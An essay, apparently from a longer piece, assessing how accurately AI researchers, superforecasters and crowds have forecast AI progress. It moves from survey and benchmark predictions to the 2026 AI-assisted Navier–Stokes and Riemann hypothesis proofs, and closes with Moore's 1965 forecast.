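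The forecast for the school essay is also less clearly a success than it looks. The date of 2023 comes only from the researchers who were asked to name a year for a given probability. When Grace and colleagues combined their answers with those of researchers who were asked for a probability for a given year, the date became 2026, which is three years too late on Alexander's grading. Levermore also didn't accept that AI had written a good enough essay by February 2023, partly because a teacher had given two history essays by ChatGPT 9 out of 20 or less. In the discussion under *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress*, he calculated that counting the task as done would raise the researchers' Brier score to 0.24, removing most of their advantage over someone who always says 50%.

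The wording also made the forecasts hard to score. The researchers had to say when a feat would be "feasible", meaning that a well-funded laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to, but Levermore could only check what laboratories had done in public. He thought that nobody had seriously tried to master Angry Birds. If so, the researchers' forecast for that game, which was counted as their worst error, may have been correct.

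### The same waits six years later

Alexander lost faith in the researchers when he saw the 2022 answers. In the discussion of Levermore's scores, he suggested that the first group had only been lucky. By then, nine feats had come earlier than the 2022 group expected and none later. The group had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early.

The count of nine early feats and no late ones is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems. The earliest date in the 2022 forecasts was 2024, and Alexander was counting in 2023, so no feat could have been late. Three of the nine had already happened when Grace sent out the questions. Five more arrived together with ChatGPT about three months after the survey closed, so those five misses should count as little more than one.

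The most revealing forecasts may be those for three feats that AI had already achieved. In 2022, the researchers expected a program to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but the program Pluribus had beaten champion players in 2019. They also expected two feats achieved in 2021 to happen in 2025. They may have assumed that a question about something already done must have a harder meaning. Alexander checked this by looking at the five feats that were still unachieved but that ChatGPT would soon manage. The researchers expected these to take four to ten years, much the same as other hard problems. It seems more likely that many of them didn't know what had happened outside their own specialties. This fits Yudkowsky's point about peak knowledge, although here the results were public.

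Alexander also measured how far the forecast dates had moved between the surveys. The median change was three years. It would have been zero if researchers had kept to their original dates, and six if they had given the same number of years again. Grace and colleagues report that 15 of the 18 milestones they compared with 2016 had moved later. Alexander relates this to Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts always put human-level AI about thirty years away.

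These figures come closer than any anecdote to measuring the habit the argument describes, of predicting the same wait whatever the year. But some of the movement was reasonable. By 2022 the date for folding laundry had passed and robots still couldn't do it well, so a sensible forecaster would have moved the date later, as the player with the twenty-sided die does after each failed roll. The delay is harder to excuse for answering simple factual questions, where the forecast moved from 2021 to the middle of 2026 just before ChatGPT could do it. Researchers also brought some dates forward, from 2051 to 2027 for matching the best students in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest, and from 2066 to 2037 for proving theorems worthy of top journals.

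One of the 2023 forecasts has since failed by a wide margin. The preprint by Grace and colleagues predicted that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years. That would be 2050, the year Tao later suggested for the Riemann hypothesis. The proof came three years after the survey, although Alpöge had guided Claude towards it. The researchers, who knew the methods, therefore forecast no better than Tao, who knew the problem, but they answered three years earlier and had much weaker models to judge from.

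### One professor's two attempts

Benchmark scores leave less room for argument about whether a forecast was right. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted the best scores AI would reach by June 2022 on two tests. One was MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best model had recently scored about 7%. Its creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and thought real progress would need new algorithms. The other was MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects, on which GPT-3 had scored 44%.

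According to Planned Obsolescence, the superforecasters expected a score of about 13% on MATH and thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. The actual score was 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the actual score was 68%. Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH was even lower than theirs, although he thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did. The specialist underestimated progress more than the generalists did, as the argument predicts, but this is evidence from one specialist and one test.

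Steinhardt tried again in mid-2022, with forecasts for July 2023. The MATH result came at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had given a 59% chance to a higher score. The MMLU result came at the 66th percentile. If he had still been badly underestimating progress, both results would probably have fallen near the top of his range. Two results are too few to show that he was now well calibrated, but he had learned a good deal from one well-publicised failure. Perhaps most researchers don't improve in this way because they never write down a forecast that could prove wrong. Planned Obsolescence could find no similar advance predictions from other researchers for the 2021 contest.

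### Specialists against generalists

The best comparison of the two groups comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease made forecasts on 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. Philip Tetlock's earlier studies had found that specialists in politics did little better than well-read outsiders, and the tournament could test whether the same was true of specialists in AI.

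By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The QuALITY benchmark consists of questions about long passages of text.

| What happened | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
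| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress. On average, the experts gave these results a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. For the Olympiad, the experts' forecast was close to Paul Christiano's 8%, while the superforecasters' was below 2.5%.

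Multiplying the probabilities each group gave to the four results yields about 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters, so the results were about 65 times more likely under the experts' forecasts. This ratio overstates the experts' advantage because it treats the results as independent, when better language models improved all four. If we treat them as a single event, the ratio falls to about three, which is typical of the individual questions. The fair figure is somewhere between three and 65. Even a ratio of three favours the experts, and is evidence against the claim that people close to a field judge its timing worse than others do.

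The Institute singled out these four results from resolved questions that included other measures of AI progress, so the comparison may not hold for AI in general. The experts had also agreed to spend time on a tournament about threats to humanity, so they may have taken rapid progress more seriously than the typical conference author, and perhaps only a few of them were frontier researchers.

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on the climate questions. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts predicted 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in AI, but there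 it made their forecasts more accurate.

The tournament suggests that people tend to be hopeful about the field they have chosen. If the difficulty specialists feel in their work were the main influence on their forecasts, they should have been more pessimistic than the superforecasters each time. Specialists may still be too cautious when their field speeds up sharply, as AI did. But their closeness to the work doesn't explain why their AI forecasts were late, since the superforecasters, who weren't close to it, were even later.

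Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters of either kind were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median forecast of many people improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

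The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts well for nuclear weapons or energy could still have missed the jump on MATH. But the rules take almost no effort to use, and an expert whose forecast differs from the trend should be able to say why.

Persuasion didn't always improve the forecasts. The experts and superforecasters both ended up predicting that the most expensive AI training run of 2030 would cost between about $100 million and $180 million, while Ajeya Cotra of Planned Obsolescence expected the largest run to pass $1 billion by 2025. A reader who checked the details found that the experts had started much higher than the superforecasters and, after discussion, had come down by more than the superforecasters had moved up. Low scores had a similar pull on the grant evaluators.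 If the experts' first answers were closer to the truth, debating the superforecasters made their forecasts worse.

### When the crowd moved first

Metaculus users are also mostly generalists, and their forecasts changed at a different time from the researchers'. On one question, they estimated when an AI would be able to pass a school-leaving exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. According to Alexander, the estimate started at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3 and then rose again. It dropped sharply around April 2022, when Google described a large language model called PaLM, which mainly showed that the known scaling laws still held. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly affected the estimate.

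The researchers in Grace's survey answered between June and August 2022, a few months after PaLM, and their date for HLMI was still 2060. They moved it earlier only in 2023, after the release of products that impressed the public. HLMI is a much higher standard than the one in the crowd's question. Even so, the crowd seems to have changed its mind because of a technical result and the researchers after a public success, which is the opposite of what the researchers' expertise would suggest.

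The crowd's forecast was unsteady. The crowd moved its date two decades earlier, reversed much of that change without a clear reason, and then moved the date earlier again. If its 2023 estimate was right, its 2020 estimate was 25 years too late.

Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation, funded a Metaculus tournament of shorter-range forecasts on AI progress, and by June 2023 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. The crowd's forecasts were too low for benchmark scores and too high for computing power and the number of research papers, so they showed no bias overall. They were only slightly better than pure ignorance, which is weak evidence of skill. Some of the measures had little to do with AI, such as one that tracked the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Still, benchmarks are only part of AI progress, and judging forecasters on them alone would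 suggest that they expect progress too late, when the number of papers may suggest the opposite.

### Forecasting one year ahead

By 2025 some people had learned to expect large gains. The website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people, most of them reached through social media and its newsletter. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some experience working on or studying AI, and most of those had five years or less. Some had excellent records as forecasters. Half of the group expected HLMI by 2030, compared with 2047 in Grace's last survey.

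These are their median forecasts on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Score when they forecast | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, or 72% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
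| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The group correctly expected enormous improvements. The first results from o3 helped the forecasters somewhat, by showing them much of the year's progress on FrontierMath and SWE-bench in advance. Most of those who explained their Cybench answers either hadn't extended the existing trend or thought that companies would keep quiet about models that were good at hacking.

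People who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but not more accurate ones. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, though the difference could be due to chance. Someone can be right about next year's scores and still be badly wrong about when machines will do every job, or the reverse.

The group expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else, yet its largest mistake was to underestimate revenue. It predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be earning at a combined rate of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the true rate was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an old starting figure of $4.7 billion when the real one at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters also assumed that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling the correct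 figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold. The group also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, predicting 2% when only about 0.6% did.

### A monthly panel

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review written largely by language models, lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The Forecasting Research Institute had begun to collect more of them in 2025, through monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. These surveys, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), will make it possible to follow the same people's forecasts for years.

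"Expert" has a broad meaning here. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which also included a question on the Millennium Prize problems, lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 people at policy think tanks. If the experts predict advances too late, the error may come from people who have never trained a model.

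In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score that AI models would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

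A reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems. A score of 33% therefore meant five correct answers, and 14% would have meant about two. Several earlier models had solved one problem each, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three. The experts' forecast was too low, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence of how far off it was.

In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast AI progress on a measure by METR, a group that tests AI systems. METR times human experts on software tasks, then finds how long a task can be before a model's success rate drops below 80%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, three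 days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

That result had already passed the public's forecast and was within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left. The panel's forecasts could still prove right, but only if progress nearly stopped. The forecasters had expected fast progress, since going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 means more than doubling in about eight months. But they seem not to have allowed for the possibility that a company had already made most of that gain and METR had yet to publish it.

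Their longer forecasts assumed a sharp slowdown. The median expert expected models to manage eight-hour tasks by 2030. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 takes 1.2 doublings, and so does going from 3.4 to 8, but the experts expected the first increase to take eight months and the second at least three years. A forecaster who assumed the same pace for both would have predicted eight-hour tasks in 2027. There could be good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as a shortage of money or chips, or the difficulty of keeping a model reliable through a full day's work.

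The superforecasters expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks by 2028, the experts by 2030 and the public by 2037. The superforecasters also gave a slightly earlier median date than the experts for when a majority of the panel will agree that AGI exists, 2047 against 2050. In the 2022 tournament, the experts had expected more from AI than the superforecasters did. The superforecasters may have learned from their larger errors, or the difference may come from a panel that includes so many economists and policy researchers. We can't yet tell which, because the panel's long-range forecasts are still open.

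In a survey published in February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters when AI would overtake them on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill. The Institute's summary described them as "bullish" about AI's chances, but Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that the full report did not match that description. By July, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary table, which covers questions drawn from published data, according to the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Until shortly before, only one had. An AI system had also moved ahead of them on questions from prediction markets, which more often concern one-off events that nobody can forecast by extrapolating a trend.

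## Mathematicians and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 2025 to 2026

Some of the same panels and prediction sites collected forecasts about the Millennium Prize problems. They are a useful test because the Clay Mathematics Institute chose all seven in 2000, long before anyone could know which would suit a computer. By the start of 2026, mathematicians had solved one. Between 8 September and 20 November that year, AI played a large part in solving two more, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis.

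The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly prime numbers occur. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard formula overestimates this count by about 130. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number we count up to, which for a million is 1,000. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that no tighter general limit on the error is possible.

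The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. Its input is a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part, and the inputs that make the output zero are called zeros. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the zeros all have a real part between 0 and 1. Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros outside these exceptions have a real part of exactly ½, so that they lie on one vertical line.

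Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that hundreds of papers and books explore what follows from the hypothesis. Far fewer people tried to prove it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reports that most serious mathematicians would never have tried, because they thought it a waste of time. The problem had hardly any frontier researchers because no known method came close to solving it. The usual explanation for late forecasts, that researchers judge by the difficulty of their daily work, therefore doesn't quite apply to mathematicians who thought the proof was decades away.

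Terence Tao gave a different reason in March 2026. In an interview that Williams quotes, he said mathematicians were "pretty sure" that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a connection between two areas that nobody had linked before.

### Guesses from 2024 and 2025

The best early guess came from Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim, the founders of Harmonic, a company that builds AI for mathematics. In a podcast from 2024 or earlier, they guessed that the Navier–Stokes problem might be solved in 2026 and the Riemann hypothesis "maybe" in 2029 (the transcript is on a web page called *An AI human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem*). The first guess was right to the year, and the second was three years too late. Few other people named a year for either problem and came so close, though Tenev and Achim were guessing casually in conversation and, as founders of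 such a company, had good reason to sound hopeful.

In January 2025, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind said that a Millennium problem was close to being solved. Twenty months later, OpenAI announced a solution to one. Hassabis was right if "close" means within two years, but the solution came from a different company. He could see DeepMind's unpublished work, so he may have had a particular project in mind. If so, his remark is better evidence of what DeepMind was attempting than of his ability to forecast the whole field.

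Others thought it was irresponsible even to talk about such results. According to Häggström, Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee in September 2024 of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis.

Metaculus users had been forecasting a demanding version of the event. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI to solve a Millennium problem on its own and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In January 2025 the median date was December 2033, almost nine years away. By June 2026 it had moved to December 2035, nine and a half years away, although AI had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in the meantime. The argument predicts this pattern among frontier researchers, but these forecasters were a general crowd. Fewer than twenty people had answered, so one or two new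 forecasters could have moved the median.

A larger group of 61 people forecast when anyone would solve the next Millennium problem. In November 2025, a question page opened by isinlor (2020) showed their median forecast as September 2031, with a 25% chance of a solution by October 2028. The solution came five years before their median date, though well within the range they thought possible.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel a similar question in August and September 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

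Extrapolating from the past rate of solutions would have given nearly the same answers. One problem solved in 25 years is about a 4% chance a year. From the time of the survey, that gives a 9% chance by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. For the first five years, the experts' forecast was about what we'd expect if people kept solving these problems at the old rate and AI helped every time. They expected AI to speed up the work mainly in the 2030s. One solved problem is too little to estimate a rate reliably, but the similarity suggests that the panel's near-term numbers contained little information about how fast AI was improving.

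How the panel's question resolves depends on what counts as solving. Under the Clay Institute's prize rules, as the online encyclopedia MathWorld summarises them, a solution must appear in a suitable publication, win general acceptance among mathematicians and wait two years after publication. If the panel's question required the prize, nothing found in the autumn of 2026 could count before late 2028, and the 2027 question would resolve to "no". But the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives the wording as "solve or substantially assist in solving" and doesn't mention an award. On that wording, AI did in about a year what the median expert had given a 10% chance of happening by 2027.

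The same events could fail the Metaculus test, because Alpöge guided Claude throughout and neither result had yet passed journal review. Forecasters who interpreted the wording differently could therefore have expected the same events in 2026 and still have given very different dates.

### From useful assistant to Millennium problem

At the start of 2026, AI had done nothing in mathematics comparable to solving a Millennium problem. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) described models that could do weeks of a mathematician's work in a day, but added that no single result was yet "a world-beating breakthrough".

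Results came much faster in the following months. On 20 May OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known question about distances between points. On 19 July Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim in algebra (Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). OpenAI announced ten more results on 1 August.

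Some mathematicians changed their forecasts as this happened. A Scientific American columnist who regularly asks mathematicians which Millennium problem will be solved next wrote in August that they had begun to give a new answer, a problem that experts had previously described as centuries out of reach. Judging by the columnist's hints, it was probably Navier–Stokes.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize question is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or whether some quantity can become infinite in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its model had shown that this breakdown can happen (De Toffoli and Duede, *After Math*, 2026).

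Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on a rival proof with help from several language models. Buckmaster recalled that their progress had been slow for most of the previous year. Then in mid-August they obtained breakdown results for two related sets of equations within a day. They published their own solution to Navier–Stokes on 20 November, and Williams describes it as stronger than OpenAI's. In July, the year of slow progress would have been a poor guide to how soon the result would come. Nobody seems to have recorded a forecast from Buckmaster, so his experience shows how a researcher could misjudge the timing, but not whether he did.

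After OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". But people had been measuring chess programs against human players for decades, and the Millennium problems had no comparable rating to extrapolate from.

### What Anthropic said in August

A month before the Navier–Stokes result, Anthropic described an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, while he mostly sent messages like "keep going".

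Claude combined several mathematicians' published results to prove that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on Riemann's line, though it didn't prove the hypothesis. Mathematicians' previous best figure, after decades of gradual improvement, was 41.6%.

Anthropic wrote that it did not expect "the techniques Claude used" to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that even on a very optimistic view there was "no pathway" from these approaches to the real problem. One obstacle is that even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the critical line would not settle the hypothesis, because some could still lie off it. Perfect squares, for example, make up 0% of the whole numbers in the long run, yet there are infinitely many of them.

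Both statements were apparently right about the techniques. The proof that Alpöge and Claude completed in November took another route, and Alpöge's timeline of it begins in October. The two arguments both draw on André Weil's work on a quantity whose sign depends on where the zeros are, but Weil did that work in the mid-twentieth century, and every number theorist who attempted the problem could have used it.

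Readers could easily have taken Anthropic's statement as a forecast about the hypothesis, however. Scientific American opened its report by saying the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That was true of the distance left along the route Claude had taken, but the time until a proof also depends on the ability of those searching for it. With almost no mathematical guidance, a model took only days to find a useful combination of published papers that specialists had not found. Anyone who took that ability into account should have expected a proof sooner than before, even if they agreed with everything Maynard said.

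Anthropic's post came close to making this point when it mentioned that Claude had at first doubted its own result, and suggested that Claude, "like many of us, underestimates the rate of AI progress".

### The six weeks before the proof

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems in mathematics, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Most of the results came from a single prompt, according to Quanta's coverage as summarised by Torres (2026) in *No. 035*.

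Mathematicians already knew that the zeros have real parts below 1, but they couldn't rule out real parts arbitrarily close to 1. A quasi-Riemann theorem shows that the real parts of all the zeros are at least some fixed distance below 1. The first version established a distance of one-millionth for one family of functions related to zeta. On 12 October, Thorner (2026) used an AI prover to raise the distance to 1/6000 for a much wider family, in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quoted a mathematician who called the implications "staggering".

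The full hypothesis needs a distance of ½, so 1/6000 was only 0.03% of the way there. But the distance had grown 167-fold in six days, and at that rate it would have reached ½ before the end of October. Neither calculation is a sensible forecast. The first numbers in a new kind of theorem are often crude, so other people can improve them quickly, but the improvements usually stop well short of the best possible value. A number theorist would have known this and been right not to extrapolate, even though extrapolating would have given a date that was wrong by only a few weeks.

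Alpöge's timeline starts on the same day, with an argument that OpenAI published on 6 October (Mowshowitz identifies it as the "Stepanov determinant"). Stepanov's method was an established way to prove an easier version of the Riemann hypothesis for algebraic systems called function fields. It relies on expressions with repeated zeros, such as x³, which has a triple zero at x = 0. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, because detecting a repeated zero requires something like calculus, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

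The OpenAI argument did not need the repetition. Alpöge and Claude then found a way to imitate it by chaining together many operations called theta lifts. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X theta lifts, or about a million for primes up to a trillion. Alpöge identified this suggestion as the one that would most astonish other mathematicians.

According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the chains of theta lifts, together with much other modern number theory, give an upper bound on certain weighted sums over the primes. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would make such a sum exceed its bound, so there can't be one. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there can't be one to the left either.

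The timeline ends on 16 November, 41 days after it began. Alpöge had worked with Claude on other problems for months, but a key ingredient of this proof wasn't public until the timeline's first day. In August, even someone who had read all the published literature wouldn't have seen it.

Forecasters had some opportunity to react. About a month before the announcement, probably after OpenAI's October release, Tao speculated in a video interview that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. According to Williams, superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 10% chance that somebody would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. This was roughly ten times what the old rate of one problem in 25 years would imply for the last few months of a year, so Navier–Stokes had clearly affected their forecasts. Their forecast was the easiest to defend of those made that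 autumn, since events with a 10% chance should happen fairly often.

These are the dates that people gave for the Riemann hypothesis itself:

| Made in | By | Expected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 or earlier | Harmonic's founders | 2029 | about 3 years too late |
| July 2026 | Metaculus users | the 2040s | at least 13 years too late |
| October 2026 | Terence Tao | 2050 | about 24 years too late |
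| November 2026 | Metaculus users | 2035 | about 9 years too late |

The oldest forecast was the most accurate, although later forecasters had far more evidence. We shouldn't make much of this, because people dig up old guesses when they turn out well. But it suggests that the forecasters differed mainly in how fast they expected AI to improve, and much less in what they knew about the zeta function.

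Tao had forecast some of AI's progress well. *the 2026 prediction* (2026) recalls that in 2023, after experimenting with GPT-4, he expected AI of 2026, "when used properly", to be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research. That was bold at the time, and by the spring of 2026 it looked about right. He was much better at forecasting how useful AI would be to mathematicians like him, which he was measuring himself, than when it would solve a problem nobody had a plan for. The 2050 remark was also speculation about a single date, and he may not have been confident in it.

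### Was the problem easier than people thought?

One reply is that the forecasters were right about AI but misjudged the problem. Häggström quotes a commenter who suggested that a problem solved sooner than expected was perhaps easier than expected. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, accepted this but answered that much better methods for building AI might then be "easier than expected" too.

Some evidence supports the reply. Most of the length of Alpöge's original proof, about 17 million lines, came from how Claude and Alpöge had written it, so it exaggerates the difficulty of the problem. A version of about 76,000 lines appeared five days later, on 25 November, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports computer checks that confirmed both versions. Once somebody had found the idea, other people could also build on it within days. On 29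 November Axiom Math (2026), in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields*, extended the method to a wider class of functions, using several theorems from the published literature.

A human proof from the same period would be stronger evidence that the problem was ready to be solved. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil published a long draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI (*Hurried Announcement*, 2026). Vakil said that Brian Conrad had been checking it for months and that it was "so far looking good". But Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready and has a number of problems. Unless somebody repairs it, it is weak evidence of how hard the hypothesis was to prove.

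The main difficulty with the reply is that the Riemann hypothesis wasn't the only problem solved. When a company tries its model on many problems and announces the ones it solved, we should expect those to be the easy ones. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that this suspicion was reasonable for earlier results, but that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the one to watch. The Millennium list was also fixed in advance. At the old rate of one solution in 25 years, the chance of two or more in one year is less than one in a thousand. Better solvers explain both solutions. Otherwise, two of the seven problems had been easy all along and people happened to discover this in the same autumn, though no one had solved either until AI models got good at mathematics, which would be a strange coincidence.

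How easy a proof is to find also depends on who is looking. Tao's condition from March seems to have been met, at least in part, since Alpöge described the proof as combining two quite different ideas. After a first look, Tao wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it appeared to use the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory. Another number theorist, Filippo Nuccio, told Quanta that it drew on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Very few people could know all of that well enough to see which parts fit together, and Alpöge said that he had little mastery of one of the main areas. A model trained on most of the literature is in a better position. So Tao may have been right about what the proof would need but wrong to assume that finding it would take about as long as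 it takes people.

Others had expected the problem to require far more than mathematical ability. Andrew Sutherland of MIT said in 2024 that he would not want to meet an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that mathematicians' jobs would be "the least of our problems". He may yet be right, but Williams notes that the ability to solve such problems might not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model that has it could still struggle to plan a wedding.

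### What different insiders could see

Number theorists found the route hard to recognise even after Alpöge had sketched it. One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that Alpöge's announcement "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. If that expert had heard the plan in October, without the code, they would presumably have given it a very low chance. Number theorists knew why the familiar approaches fell short, and Maynard's judgment of the August techniques was sound. But the forecast depended on an unfamiliar combination that they had no experience of judging.

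A researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic could see that each new model solved harder problems than the last, and OpenAI's staff knew what was in the October release before anyone else did. They could reasonably have expected more famous problems to be solved soon. To predict that the Riemann hypothesis would be one of them, they would also have had to know that somebody would find a workable approach and keep at it.

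It is still unclear how much this result depended on one person. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) considers Alpöge perhaps the most adept person at getting AI to prove new theorems, but can't tell how much of that is due to skill rather than access to better models and more computing power. Quanta's reporter thought that this result, unlike other recent AI results, seemed to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. Colleagues who knew how good the model was could have foreseen the result if the model did most of the work, but if Alpöge's judgment was essential, they would have needed to know about the work he was doing at night.

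Alpöge himself saw the proof coming only near the end. As a student he had secretly planned to work on the hypothesis, but not until decades later in his career. He says it wasn't clear to him that the problem would be solved until he found a new proof of the function-field version, which his timeline dates to 19 October or later. That was at most four weeks before he and Claude finished, whereas the Wrights and Fermi had seen their breakthroughs coming several months ahead. Alpöge led the project and had better information than anyone else, so his short warning is the best support so far for Yudkowsky's strong claim that even people at the front of a field can't see a breakthrough coming years ahead. If a reporter had asked him for a forecast on 1 October, he might honestly have answered that a proof was several years away.

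Since the proof, some forecasters have become much more optimistic about an early answer to P versus NP, the most prominent Millennium problem still open. It asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mowshowitz quotes Patrick McKenzie, a writer on finance and technology, who noticed that prices in real-money markets implied a chance of over 50% that the problem would be answered before 2028, up from 5% a week earlier. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but the new price is an overreaction. McKenzie had stayed out of the market, partly because he didn't believe he had a better "whisper network" than the people he would be trading against.

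## Insiders who were right in advance, and insiders who were too early

Plenty of insiders have correctly predicted when a hard problem in their field would be solved, and plenty have predicted a date that was too early. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, has done both. So working on a hard problem doesn't always make researchers expect its solution too late.

### Moore's five points

In 1965 Gordon Moore ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, which made integrated circuits, silicon chips that hold many electronic components. Putting more components on a chip made each component cheaper, until too many of the chips came out faulty. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) put the number with the lowest cost per component at 50. That number had been doubling about every year, and Moore saw no reason it wouldn't keep doubling for at least ten years, which would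 bring it to 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he extrapolated from five data points.

The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* reports nine doublings in those ten years, not the ten Moore predicted. His figure was therefore about twice the true one, but the number was doubling about every year, so his date was only about a year too early.

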